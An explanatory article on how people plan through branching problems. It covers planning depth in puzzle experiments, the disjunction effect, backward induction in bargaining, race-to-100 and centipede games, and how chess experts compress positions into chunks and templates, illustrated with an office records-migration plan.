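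Daniel and colleagues point out that the large win made it obvious where to divide the problem. Most plans have no such marker, and finding the best way to divide a problem can itself be hard. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes a general measure, by which a set of subgoals is good if it leads to good plans without much work to find them, on average over all the tasks a person might face in that setting. By this measure, the best way to divide the office's records move could depend on whether the manager will ever have to move records again.

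People often reverse a choice when they have planned only the first part of a problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people phone puzzles in which they had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Players could undo part of their path, and did so most on large grids that also required them to plan many gems ahead. The researchers suggest that people can take in a small, simple puzzle as a whole, but on a larger one they have to plan a section, follow it and look again. Undoing a path took the players only a few seconds. The office manager can't undo a failed export as easily, so she has more reason to plan the later stages before she starts.

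### Do people plan as far ahead as they need to?

The gem experiment mainly tested whether people plan to the same depth for every problem. The researchers made 90 puzzles and ran eight computer planners on them, which considered between one and eight gems at a time. A planner that considers too few gems may take the nearest ones and reach a dead end. For example, planners that consider four gems or fewer all fail on a puzzle that needs a depth of five.

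Of the 160 people who signed up, the analysis includes the 65 who tried at least 80 of the puzzles. For each person and puzzle, the researchers counted the gems collected before the player first undid part of the path, and compared this with the same count from 500 runs of each planner. At every required depth from one to eight, the planner that considered that many gems was most often the closest match to people. Eluchans and colleagues conclude that people adapt their depth to the problem and tend to use the smallest depth that will solve it.

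People may not have planned eight gems ahead. Anyone who solves a puzzle of depth eight, by whatever method, will collect more gems than a shallow planner that gets stuck, and so will look like a deep planner. The players preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points over points on the shortest path. This preference may have kept them out of dead ends without much planning.

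The result is also weaker under a different model. Planners that sometimes moved at random fit people's moves better, and people's choices appeared more random on the puzzles that required more depth. Among these planners, the adaptive one still did better than most fixed-depth ones, but the researchers could no longer distinguish it from one that always considered eight gems. Eluchans and colleagues say the experiment doesn't identify the method people use.

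Depths in the two games also can't be compared directly, because they count different units. A depth of five here means five gems, and a player may pass through several points of the grid to reach each one. In Snider's game, a depth of five means five single moves.

### Why a few branches may be enough

With limited time, a planner can look a short way along many routes or a long way along a few. To compare these options, suppose each step on each route is worth 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the routes share no steps. The planner can look at a fixed number of steps before choosing a route, and the steps she hasn't looked at are worth 0 on average. The table gives the total she can expect from the best route she finds.

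| 12 steps to look at | Expected total | 100 steps to look at | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 routes, 1 step each | 1.0 | 100 routes, 1 step each | 1.0 |
| 6 routes, 2 steps each | 1.6 | 20 routes, 5 steps each | 3.9 |
| 4 routes, 3 steps each | 1.7 | 10 routes, 10 steps each | 4.8 |
| 3 routes, 4 steps each | 1.6 | 5 routes, 20 steps each | 5.2 |
| 2 routes, 6 steps each | 1.4 | 2 routes, 50 steps each | 4.0 |
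| 1 route, 12 steps | 0 | 1 route, 100 steps | 0 |

Looking at only one route is useless, because the planner has nothing to compare it with. Looking at one step of every route is nearly as bad, because no first step can be worth more than 1. The best number of routes is in between, and it hardly changes as the planner gets more time. She should look at four routes if she can examine 12 steps in total and about five if she can examine 100, so nearly all of the extra effort should go into following routes further.

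Two things cause this. First, the totals of long routes vary more than those of short ones, roughly in proportion to the square root of their length, so choosing among long routes is worth more. Second, each additional route raises the expected best total by less than the one before. If the totals follow a bell curve, the best of two routes is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five is 1.16 above it and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Doubling the routes from five to ten therefore increases this figure by about a third. But it also halves the distance the planner can follow each route, which reduces the spread by more than a quarter, so the net result is a slight loss.

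In the calculation, later steps matter as much as earlier ones and are just as easy to foresee. If the first step decides nearly everything, it is better to look at many first steps, as people did in the clicking experiment. If distant steps can only be guessed, looking far along a route is worth less than the table suggests. The table also measures success by the average total. Someone who needs to rule out a disaster cannot stop after five routes just because a sixth would add little to the average.

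### Hundreds of points in a small memory

In the longest problems in the task with six boxes, eight moves with two options each make 2^8 = 256 sequences, and the full tree has 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 256 = 510 continuations. Even the pruning model covers this whole tree. Because a tree that size can be cut in an immense number of ways, Huys and colleagues had the model calculate the value of everything and give each later step less weight, according to the chance that the person would have thought that far, rather than simulate a person who cuts off branches one by one. A good fit therefore shows that people's choices respond to later rewards in about this way, but not that anyone considered all 510 continuations.

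They probably didn't have time to go through all 510 continuations. Brain recordings that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that people imagine future steps at two speeds. The faster process takes 40 to 200 milliseconds per step. The slower one takes about 800 milliseconds per step and is probably closer to what people experience as planning. Going through 510 continuations once would take nearly seven minutes at the slower speed and about 20 to 100 seconds at the faster speed, if the person never lost their place.

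A planner can search the tree without keeping all of it in mind, so memory is less of an obstacle than the tree's size suggests. She can follow one sequence at a time and remember only that sequence, the best one so far and their totals. For eight moves, that means 16 left-or-right choices and two numbers, which is still a lot to remember while doing sums, but much less than the tree's 510 items.

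The tree also shrinks because there are only six boxes, so different sequences lead to the same box. Working backwards, she has to make at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 37 choices between two moves, instead of the 255 in the full tree. Routes also overlap in Snider's grid, where 16 routes of four steps pass through only 14 disks. If she already remembers a good sequence from some of the boxes, as the participants in the 2015 experiment did, she has even fewer choices to make.

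The large fitted trees and the small estimates of memory don't directly contradict each other, because a person who can keep only a few things in mind at once can still consider many one after another. But a long search in the head should be unreliable even if each step is easy, as the Minesweeper results suggest. People more likely examined a small part of these trees, remembered some useful sequences and relied on learned estimates for the rest. The models fit because this usually leads to the same choices as searching the whole tree.

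### Steps, choices and outcomes

An estimate of planning depth does not give the number of branches people consider. Someone who looks at 30 continuations could cover every branch of a two-option tree to a depth of four (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30), or follow five separate routes for six steps each, or three routes for ten. To convert a depth into a number of branches, researchers have to assume how people search, and the clicking experiment shows that people search differently when the rewards are in different places. The evidence supports a depth of about four or five moves in Snider's game, but it does not support an estimate of the typical number of branches.

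Each move in these experiments also had a fixed result, so the tree split only where the person had a choice. The office's plan has further splits where a stage may succeed or fail. If the manager ignores one of these outcomes, she may have no instructions when it happens, whereas ignoring an available action means, at most, that she misses a better plan.

*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* addresses this second kind of branch. It compares models in which people consider every possible result of an action with models in which they ignore unlikely ones, and it estimates planning depth separately. Ignoring unlikely results would save a lot of work on the office's plan, but the manager would be prepared only for the path on which every stage succeeds.

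The failures are also the large losses in the office's plan. People seem to stop thinking ahead when a choice leads to a large loss. If they also stop when an outcome leads to one, the manager would give the least thought to what happens after the records go missing. None of these experiments tested that, but a reviewer could guard against it by reading the plan forwards from each failure first.

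## Do people work through branches that are laid out in front of them?

A person who faces hundreds of continuations has to leave most of them out, but people often fail to work through even two branches or three steps, though nobody has to skip any at that size. How to help a reviewer depends on why this happens. A shorter plan or better notes would help if she can't keep the branches in mind, but if she just doesn't look at them, she needs something that makes her look.

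### Two outcomes and one choice

Suppose the office manager would hire a contractor for the last stage if the third stage succeeds, because he is fast, and would also hire him if it fails, because he is good at repairs. She can therefore book him today without waiting for the result. This is an example of what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose an action whether or not an event happens should choose it while the event is still unknown.

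Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) that people often break this rule. They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and to say whether they would play it again. 69 per cent chose to play again when they imagined that they had won, 59 per cent when they imagined that they had lost, and only 36 per cent when they did not know the result. Each person answered all three questions, at least a week apart. When Tversky and Shafir put each question to a separate group of 71 people, the results were nearly the same (69, 57 and 38 per cent). These percentages are from *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020).

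Another of their problems was about buying a holiday. A student might buy one as a reward if she has just passed an exam, or as a consolation if she has just failed. A student still waiting for the result has neither reason yet, and may pay a fee to put off the decision, even though she would buy the holiday either way.

This is the disjunction effect (a disjunction is an "either–or" statement, such as "I either won or lost"). Tversky and Shafir suggest that people are often reluctant to think through what each outcome would mean for them. In support, they report that people do follow the sure-thing principle once they know what they would prefer after each outcome. *Uncertainty and the Difficulty of Thinking Through Disjunctions* (Shafir, 1994) extends the explanation to various simple reasoning problems that people often get wrong.

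If they are right, the mistake has little to do with memory, since there are only two outcomes to consider and a reminder is enough to correct it. But a student who pays to wait for her exam result may have thought through both outcomes and still prefer to know. *Paying For Confidence*, an experimental study of why people want information that won't change their decision, considers the disjunction effect as one explanation and also tests whether people value such information for its own sake.

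### How reliable is the disjunction effect?

Tversky and Shafir also compared each person's answers to the three gambling questions. Forty of the 98 people chose to play again both after a win and after a loss, but 26 of those 40 declined when they did not know the result. These 26 appear to have broken the sure-thing principle. Broekaert and colleagues object that a person may accept a gamble one day and refuse the same gamble another day, so one answer to each question can't show that anyone broke the principle.

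A short calculation supports the objection. If everyone had answered at random, with a 69 per cent chance of playing after a win, 59 per cent after a loss and 36 per cent without knowing the result, then 26 per cent (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64) would have played after both known results and declined without knowing. The real share was 27 per cent. The other seven possible sets of answers also occurred within roughly one percentage point of the predicted rates. The individual answers therefore add nothing to the evidence from the overall rates. The overall rates still need explaining, because chance variation in people's answers would not by itself make the rate without knowing so much lower than the other two.

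Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the drop in the gambling problem. As Broekaert and colleagues recount, Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) found no significant drop with the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings, with lower stakes, or with real money. Broekaert and colleagues then ran the problem online with 1,119 people and varied the order of the questions. When the questions with known results came first, the more cautious participants played less often if they didn't know the result than if they did. When the questions with unknown results came first, they played more often if they didn't know. Bolder participants showed neither pattern. A general reluctance to think through outcomes should have lowered the rate in both orders, so it can't be the whole explanation.

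The holiday result has replicated better than the gamble result. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, lists a repeat of both problems by Ziano and colleagues (2021) as mixed. The entry reports the effect as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For the holiday problem, V was 0.22 in the original study and 0.30 in the repeat. For the gamble, it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the margin of error around the lower figure included zero.

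The evidence that people put off a decision they could already make is fairly good for the holiday but weak for the gamble. The gamble may be more like most plans, where people can't buy the answer.

### Solving a game from its last move

The manager's booking depended on one event. When several choices follow one another, the best first choice depends on what somebody will do later. The way to find that choice is to start at the end, which game theorists call backward induction. The manager could use this method to reduce her fourteen million plans to 259 three-way choices.

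*King of the Hill* (2016) gives a self-contained puzzle. A lamb lies asleep in front of a line of lions. The first lion may eat the lamb but will then fall asleep, and the second lion may then eat the first, and so on down the line. Every lion would most like to eat and survive, would rather go hungry than be eaten, and knows that the others think the same way. The task is to work out whether the lamb gets eaten.

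If there is one lion, it eats the lamb, because there is no lion behind it. If there are two, the first lion stays hungry, because if it ate the lamb it would fall asleep and the second lion would eat it. If there are three, the first lion can eat safely, because the second would then face the same choice as the first of two lions and would stay hungry. The lamb therefore gets eaten when the number of lions is odd and survives when it is even.

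This tree hardly branches. Each lion either stops the game or passes it on, so a line of ten lions has only eleven possible endings. *King of the Hill* reports that most people still find the puzzle hard, though the evidence is informal trials on friends and colleagues.

In *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, Camerer and Johnson (1993) used a game in which two players have up to three rounds to divide a sum of money. The sum is $5.00 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. The first player makes the offer in rounds one and three, and the second player makes it in round two. If they still disagree after the third round, they get nothing.

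Suppose each player wants only money and accepts any offer at least as good as refusing. In round three, the first player can offer nothing and keep the whole $1.25. So in round two, the second player has to offer $1.25 to get an agreement, and keeps the other $1.25. In round one, the first player has to match what the second player would keep in round two, so the right opening offer is $1.25 out of $5.00, which takes two subtractions to work out.

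### Which rounds did the bargainers look at?

People offer much more than $1.25 in this game. They may not have worked out the later rounds, or they may want to be fair or expect the other player to reject a low offer. To separate these explanations, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, changed the opponent and recorded what people looked at.

On average, people offered another participant $2.11, which was 86 cents above the solution. They offered $1.84 to a computer program that they knew played by backward induction, although a program can't resent a mean offer. After a lesson in backward induction, they offered the program $1.22. The change of opponent removed 27 cents of the excess, and the lesson removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited calculation caused most of the excess and fairness some of it. The economist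 Vincent Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, reads the study as giving the two about equal weight.

The computer screen hid the three sums of money. A player could uncover each sum as often as she liked, but only one at a time, and she could not write them down. The sums changed from game to game, so she couldn't rely on her memory of earlier games. A player who works backwards should look at the last sum first, then go back and forth between the last and the second, then between the second and the first.

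Crawford reports that about 10 per cent of the untrained players never uncovered the last sum. Many others looked at it but did not search in anything close to backward order. The further a player's search was from that order, the further her offers were from the solution. Some players seem to have treated the first round as the whole game, while others looked only one round ahead. Only those who looked two rounds ahead considered all three rounds.

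A player could uncover the sums in any order, memorize them and work backwards in her head, in which case her search would not show how she reasoned. Crawford gives two reasons to doubt that players did this. They kept going back to sums they had already seen, and those who had the lesson came close to both the right offers and the expected order of search.

The trained players are also the best evidence that capacity was not the main problem. They used the same covered screen and had the same three sums to remember, and Johnson and colleagues say they learned the method quickly. A brief lesson can't have given them larger memories. The untrained players could presumably have solved the game too, but most did not know to start with the last round. Most players did look at the last sum at some point without knowing what to do with it, so "not looking" is only part of the explanation.

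### The same step ten times

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) tested chess players, who ought to be good at working through branches. They recruited 206 players at two American tournaments, including 26 Grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. The participants played a game called "race to 100" in anonymous pairs. Two players take turns adding a whole number to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so it makes no difference whether a player is generous or thinks the opponent is.

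In one version, players could add any number from 1 to 10. A player who brings the total to 89 can always win, because the opponent must leave it between 90 and 99, and the player can reach 100 from any of those totals. Similarly, a player who brings the total to 78 can always reach 89 on the next turn. Going back by 11 each time gives 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1, so the first player can guarantee a win by starting with 1. In the other version, players could add only 1 to 9. The winning totals are then 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 10, and the second player can always win.

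Players can get from 0 to 100 in more than 10²⁹ different ways, but someone who works backwards needs only ten totals. She doesn't have to keep all ten in mind. Once she knows that reaching 89 wins the game, she can forget about 100 and treat 89 as the target.

When players could add 1 to 9, in 57 per cent of pairs one player reached the first winning total and made no mistakes from there. When they could add 1 to 10, the figure was 13 per cent, and in nearly two-thirds of the games nobody took control until the total reached 78 or more. Grandmasters did only slightly better than the others.

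In the harder version, about three-quarters of the players who still had the chance to take 89 did so, compared with about one in five at 78. Working back from 89 to 78 takes the same reasoning as working back from 100 to 89, with no more to remember. The gap is partly because the players who understood the game best had mostly taken control earlier, so the one-in-five figure comes from a weaker group than the whole. Even so, many players who could find 89 evidently did not repeat the reasoning to find 78.

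Players may also have succeeded at the easier version partly through something other than backward induction. Levitt and colleagues point out that the pattern is easy to spot when an opponent always stops at 60, 70 and 80, but much less obvious with 56, 67 and 78. Playing the easier version first did help with the harder one, which nearly 30 per cent of pairs then solved by the total of 12, about twice as many as when the harder version came first. This order didn't improve their memory, but it gave them a reason to look for a pattern.

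### When stopping early is the wrong test

The same chess players also played the centipede game, which had provided much of the earlier evidence about backward induction. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass. If the first player stops at once, he gets $4 and the other gets $1. If he passes and the other then stops, he gets $2 and the other gets $8. The total doubles with each pass, and if the players pass at all six decisions, the first gets $256 and the second gets $64. The second player would do better to stop at the sixth decision and take $128, so the first player should stop at the fifth, and so on back to the beginning. The first player should therefore take the $4 at the start, according to backward induction.

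Two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether chess players work through the branches in front of them. Both used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, and reasoning backward from the last move leads to stopping at the first. In *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), 69 per cent of the chess players stopped immediately, including every Grandmaster. In the experiment by Levitt and colleagues, 4 per cent did, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did. Levitt and colleagues say they followed the earlier design as closely as they could, and the conflict remains unexplained.

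They also found that fifteen players made no mistake in either race to 100, so these players could certainly work backwards. Players from this group had the first move in the centipede game ten times, and they passed every time. First players who passed earned $44.85 on average, instead of the $4 they would have earned by stopping. One Grandmaster who reached the end of the game explained that he trusted his unseen opponent.

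A person who passes may therefore have examined every branch and correctly judged that the other player won't act as the theory requires. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a plan that seems to go wrong in its later stages may have overlooked those stages, or she may have considered them and know something about the people who will carry them out.

### Planning fully or not at all

In an ordinary plan, the person who decides later is often the same one who decides now, so backward induction depends on how well she predicts her own choices. Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, explain that backward induction assumes, among other things, that people follow their plans to the end and that at each point they consider only what can still happen. Suppose a manager plans to abandon a new system after two failed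 stages, but by then will feel she has put too much work into it to stop. She has worked backwards from a choice she won't make.

Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *Do People Plan?*, tested whether people anticipate later decisions, both their own and another player's. Over half the participants did not appear to plan ahead in either case, and they got no better with experience. Hey and Knoll (2007), in *How far ahead do people plan?*, found that just over half the participants planned all the way through a series of risky decisions, while the rest did not plan ahead at all.

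This split is hard to explain by memory capacity alone. If people looked as far ahead as their memory allowed, many should have planned part of the way, as Snider's players did in the scrolling game. The all-or-nothing pattern looks more like a difference in approach, where some people see the task as requiring planning and others treat each decision separately. This conclusion relies on inferring people's thoughts from their choices, though, and the centipede game shows how that can go wrong.

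### A game that students found easy

People did much better in other experiments. The University of Georgia press release *Decision-making* describes two studies by the psychologist Adam Goodie and his colleagues, in which 136 and 232 students played a game against an unseen opponent. The student and the opponent move together along four spaces numbered 3, 2, 1 and 4, taking turns to decide whether both of them stop or go on. Stopping on a higher number improves the student's chance of winning money and reduces the opponent's. The students thought the opponent was another student, but it was a computer program.

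The student decides first, on space 3, and she should stop there. If she moves on to 2, the opponent can stop there or move to 1, from which she would move to 4, the best space for her. An opponent who foresees that last move will stop on 2, which is worse for her than 3. If she thinks only about what the opponent wants, she will expect him to move to 1, so moving on will look like a good idea.

Earlier work had suggested that people were about as likely to consider only the opponent's immediate wishes as to think any further. Goodie's students moved to the deeper kind of reasoning easily and consistently. They then did just as well with five spaces, numbered 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1, which adds a step. (The opponent would leave 5 for 1, so the student would stop on 4, so the opponent would stop on 2, so the student should again stop on 3.)

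Goodie's game is at least as deep as the three-round bargaining game, so a fixed limit on depth can't explain why some bargainers looked only one round ahead. Goodie's game was easier because the numbers were all visible, the students only had to compare them rather than subtract, and the two players wanted exactly opposite things. The students also seem to have learned the game as they played, whereas the chess players met each race only once. Goodie says that people reason this deeply if the game is simple and appeals to their interest in competition.

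The press release gives no success rates, so it's unclear how many students found the right answer, or how soon. A student who has found that stopping on 3 works can also keep doing it without thinking about the opponent. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the numbers often enough that no single habit worked.

### Limited capacity or not looking?

These experiments and the ones on memory suggest different causes of failure. Capacity limited Halford's participants, who could not relate five variables at once, and the Minesweeper players who could no longer see their earlier answers. A bargainer who never uncovers the last sum, however, hasn't looked ahead to the end of the game. Similarly, a student who pays to postpone a choice she would make anyway may not have asked herself what she would do after each result. The chess players who found 89 but not 78 fit neither explanation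 well. They had looked at the end of the game and had very little to remember, but they hadn't realized that they could use the same step again.

To find out which of these affects a reviewer, one could show her the office's plan on a screen that hides each instruction until she clicks on it. If she never opens the instructions for a failed export, she hasn't looked at them. If she opens them all and still misses a fault, one could keep everything she has opened visible. An improvement would suggest that her memory was the obstacle. If that doesn't help, one could teach her to start with the last stage and work back, as Johnson and colleagues taught the bargainers.

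The order of the tests matters because the lesson could help with several problems at once. Someone who learns to work backwards looks at the last stage, considers it at the right moment and has less to remember. Clicking to uncover a sum is also weak evidence of thinking about it, since many bargainers uncovered the last sum and didn't use it. Asking the reviewer what she would want to happen next after each outcome, one at a time, would reveal more. Tversky and Shafir found that people choose consistently once they know their own answers to such questions.

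The two causes can also overlap. A person may avoid a branch because she expects it to be too much work, and in a large plan she could well be right. If she still avoids it when there are only two branches and plenty of time, limited capacity is a poor explanation. If she examines every branch of a small plan but gives up on a larger one, she may have reached her limit or just decided that the effort isn't worth it. Paying her more for a correct answer would help distinguish the two, since money can make people try harder but can't increase the number of conditions they can relate at once.

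A reviewer with a written plan does not have to remember the branches, but she will probably still read from the top, because the first stage comes first on the page. Backward induction starts from the last stage, and most of the untrained bargainers did not work in that order on their own, even in a game with three numbers.

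## How does familiarity make a long plan short?

A chess master can look at a board for five seconds and then set up nearly all of its 25 pieces from memory. He has seen so many similar positions that he can store the board as a few familiar groups of pieces, even though his memory in general is not unusually good. Someone who knows a kind of plan well can shorten it in much the same way, but most of the evidence on how this works comes from chess.

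### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot ran the original experiment in the 1940s. He showed chess players a position from a master game they did not know, removed it after a few seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly on average, while his weakest player, a good amateur, barely managed 50 per cent.

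In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scrambled the pieces, and the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

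The master remembered 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players remembered. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. The club player and the beginner each gained 15 percentage points too, so the new positions were probably easier for everyone.

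Three players is a small sample, but according to Gobet, other researchers have since found the same advantage for experts on meaningful material in bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball. The result for scrambled boards has held up less well. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples totaling 903 people and found that experts remember even scrambled material somewhat better than novices. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. Sala and Gobet think a few small patterns survive the scrambling by chance and experts notice more of them.

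Better general memory can't explain the experts' advantage. Schneider and his co-authors (1993) describe a study by Michelene Chi that compared six child chess experts, aged ten on average, with six adult novices. The children remembered chess positions better, while the adults did better on an ordinary memory test, as adults usually do. The groups were too small for the difference on the ordinary test to be statistically significant.

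### Finding the edges of a chunk

Chase and Simon wanted to know which pieces a player stored together as chunks. They filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds. So when players rebuilt a position from memory, the researchers treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

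The relations between the pieces supported this choice. Pieces that players placed in quick succession tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares or have the same colour. Pieces placed on either side of a long pause were related about as often as expected by chance, except that neighbouring pieces that defended one another were still more common than expected.

In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, the club player's 2.6 and the beginner's 2.4. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as a row of pawns that protect one another. Chase and Simon suggest that a player keeps only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses it to look up the pieces in long-term memory.

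The master recalled 7.7 chunks per position, while the other two players recalled 5.7 and 5.3. This did not fit Chase and Simon's theory, because if everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks, the master should have had larger chunks but no more of them. They suggest that he may have organized his chunks into larger groups, or worked out where some of the pieces ought to be.

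### Templates and long-term working memory

The theory also implied that players would forget a position as soon as they turned to something else. In the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so five seconds is too short to store a new position in long-term memory. In a 1976 experiment described by Gobet, Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even when they spent the time finding the best move in a different position, their recall did not fall significantly.

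Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed an explanation in 1995 that they called *long-term working memory*. As Gobet describes it, experts learn a system of cues that lets them put new information straight into long-term memory and find it again. For example, people can memorize a list by imagining each item at a different place along a route they know well, then recall the list by going through the route in their heads. Ericsson and Kintsch applied the idea to chess, mental arithmetic, medicine and reading. In chess, the cues would be a mental board with 64 squares.

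Gobet objects that storing the pieces one by one would be too slow. A player who stores up to 32 pieces in five seconds has about 160 milliseconds for each, while the other experts Ericsson and Kintsch discuss needed at least a second per item. Storing whole groups of pieces would be fast enough, but then the player's ability to recognize the groups would explain most of the performance, leaving little for the special system of cues to explain.

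Gobet prefers the idea of *templates*, which he developed with Herbert Simon. A template is a chunk for a kind of position that the player knows very well. It has a fixed core and slots for details that vary, such as where a certain piece stands or which plan suits the position. A player can fill a slot in less than a second because the template already exists. An experienced office manager might have a similar template for moving records, with the four stages as its core and slots for the number of departments, the file format and the date of the switch.

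Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, tested players on up to five boards in a row, with five seconds for each. The players recalled a smaller share of the pieces as the number of boards grew, but the strong players still remembered more than the original chunk theory allowed. One master trained until he could reproduce nine boards with over 70 per cent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. He had learned a special memory technique, so chess skill alone is probably not enough to remember nine boards.

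Gobet concludes that templates explain the evidence best, but he helped invent the theory. The choice between the two theories matters little for plans because, under both, experts can store new details quickly by attaching them to something they already know.

### Several steps become one routine

Familiarity can shorten a plan in at least four ways, each removing a different part of the tree. One is that experienced people make a single choice where beginners make several.

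A plan with twelve steps and three options at each has 3^12 = 531,441 possible sequences. Suppose a person knows three routines of four steps each and can use them in any order, with repeats. She chooses among the three routines three times, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences. She still carries out twelve steps, but practice has linked the steps within each routine, so one step brings the next to mind without her having to compare the options again.

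The participants in the task with six boxes did something like this when they reused short sequences of moves they remembered. Chess players may do it with templates. Gobet suggests in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* that a player can search among templates as well as among moves, thinking from one familiar kind of position to the next.

Her search is shorter because she ignores nearly all the possible sequences. Four steps with three options each allow 81 sequences, and she knows three of them. Of the 531,441 complete sequences, she considers about one in 20,000. If experience has taught her good routines, most of the others are not worth considering, but she will miss a plan that needs the first half of one routine and the second half of another. Learning more routines would help her find better plans but would lengthen the search. With nine routines she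 would have 729 combinations, and with all 81 she would be back to 531,441.

She also loses some chances to stop. When she thinks of export, conversion and loading as one job, "moving the files", she may not ask what to do if the conversion fails, because she no longer sees a decision there. An experienced manager's routine may include a check at that point, but a routine learned from moves that all went well might not.

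### Many situations count as the same

A person can also shorten a plan by responding the same way to situations whose differences don't matter. In the office's four-stage plan, 15 decision points become 10 if the manager only has to count the failures. If her rule is "work department by department, and bring in the contractor after any failure", she only has to know whether anything has failed yet. That leaves seven decision points, one at the first stage and two at each later stage. The reduction is much larger for a longer plan.

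| What she needs to know about earlier stages | Decision points with 4 stages | Decision points with 12 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which ones failed | 15 | 4,095 |
| How many failed | 10 | 78 |
| Whether any failed | 7 | 23 |

The rule itself stays one sentence long however many stages the plan has.

Some evidence suggests that experts recognize kinds of situation more than particular cases. Chase and Simon's master realized that four of the nine puzzle positions came from games he knew, always within the first second. He recalled 83 per cent of the pieces in those positions and 79 per cent in the others, so recognizing the game hardly helped him. In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Klein writes that he had expected fire commanders to compare each fire with an earlier one. However, they could rarely name an earlier fire, even when the interviewers asked.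 Klein's explanation is that their many cases had merged into a general sense of what is typical.

Novices can group situations too, but grouping them well takes expertise. Gobet cites 1982 research by Chi, Robert Glaser and Ernest Rees, which found that physics experts organize problems at a more abstract level, while novices mostly go by surface features. A new manager might treat all failures with the same error message alike, while an experienced one knows that the message has two causes that need different repairs. Both managers have shortened the plan, but if the causes are equally common, the new manager's version will give the wrong instruction about half the time.

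### A learned estimate replaces everything beyond a point

A third way is to stop partway along a route and use a learned estimate for the rest, as in the plan-until-habit models:

value of a route = rewards of the steps worked out + learned estimate of the situation they lead to

With three options at each of twelve steps, someone who looks three steps ahead has 27 sequences to compare. For each sequence, she makes one estimate of how the remaining nine steps will turn out instead of considering them separately. Chess beginners make a crude estimate of this kind when they add up the value of the pieces left on the board.

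The formula doesn't show where to stop. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes looking one step further along a route only if what you might find could improve your choice enough to justify the time. Suppose a planner knows route A is worth 50 and estimates that route B is worth 40. If one more step of thought would show that B is worth either 20 or 60, with equal chance, she would switch to B half the time and gain 10 when she did, so the step is worth 5 on average. If B could only turn out to be worth 35 or 45, she would choose A in either case, so the step is worth nothing.

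In a computer simulation of this rule, a planner had to cross a grid of 49 squares to reach one corner. With no experience, it searched almost evenly in every direction. After ten practice runs from each square, it searched mainly towards the goal, even though it had moved at random during those runs. Even rough experience could therefore narrow a search. The evidence that people use learned estimates in this way comes from experiments such as Keramati and colleagues' three-step task, in which people planned some of the steps and relied on habit for the rest.

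Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that learned estimates are fast but require earlier experience, while thinking ahead can find a good action even in a new situation. A learned estimate also doesn't include the reasons behind it. A manager may feel sure that a move is safe once the files have loaded because every earlier move went well from there. If those moves went well because one careful colleague always checked the files, her confidence will be misplaced after the colleague leaves, and she won't be able to tell from the feeling alone.

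### Some branches never come up

A person saves more work by never thinking of a branch than by starting to consider it and then pruning it. If only two of the three options come to mind at each of twelve steps, 2^12 = 4,096 sequences remain, less than one per cent of the total.

Ho and colleagues studied how people simplify a problem before they plan. They call the simplified picture a *construal*. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, their summary of a 2022 paper in *Nature*, they compare it to a road map, which helps a driver plan a long trip because it leaves out the trees and houses that a satellite photograph would show.

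In their experiments, people planned routes through mazes of blue obstacles. The researchers predicted that people's construals would include, in effect, the obstacles whose removal would change the best route. An obstacle that blocks a shortcut would qualify, but one in a far corner probably would not. The researchers then tested how well people remembered each obstacle, asked how confident they were and how aware of it they had been, and tracked what they looked at as they planned. On every measure, people seemed to have formed the construals that the theory predicted.

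Ho and colleagues suggest that people work out which obstacles matter while they plan, adding and removing details and checking whether the best route changes. An expert could presumably skip much of this work because she already knows which details usually matter, but the maze experiments did not compare experts with novices.

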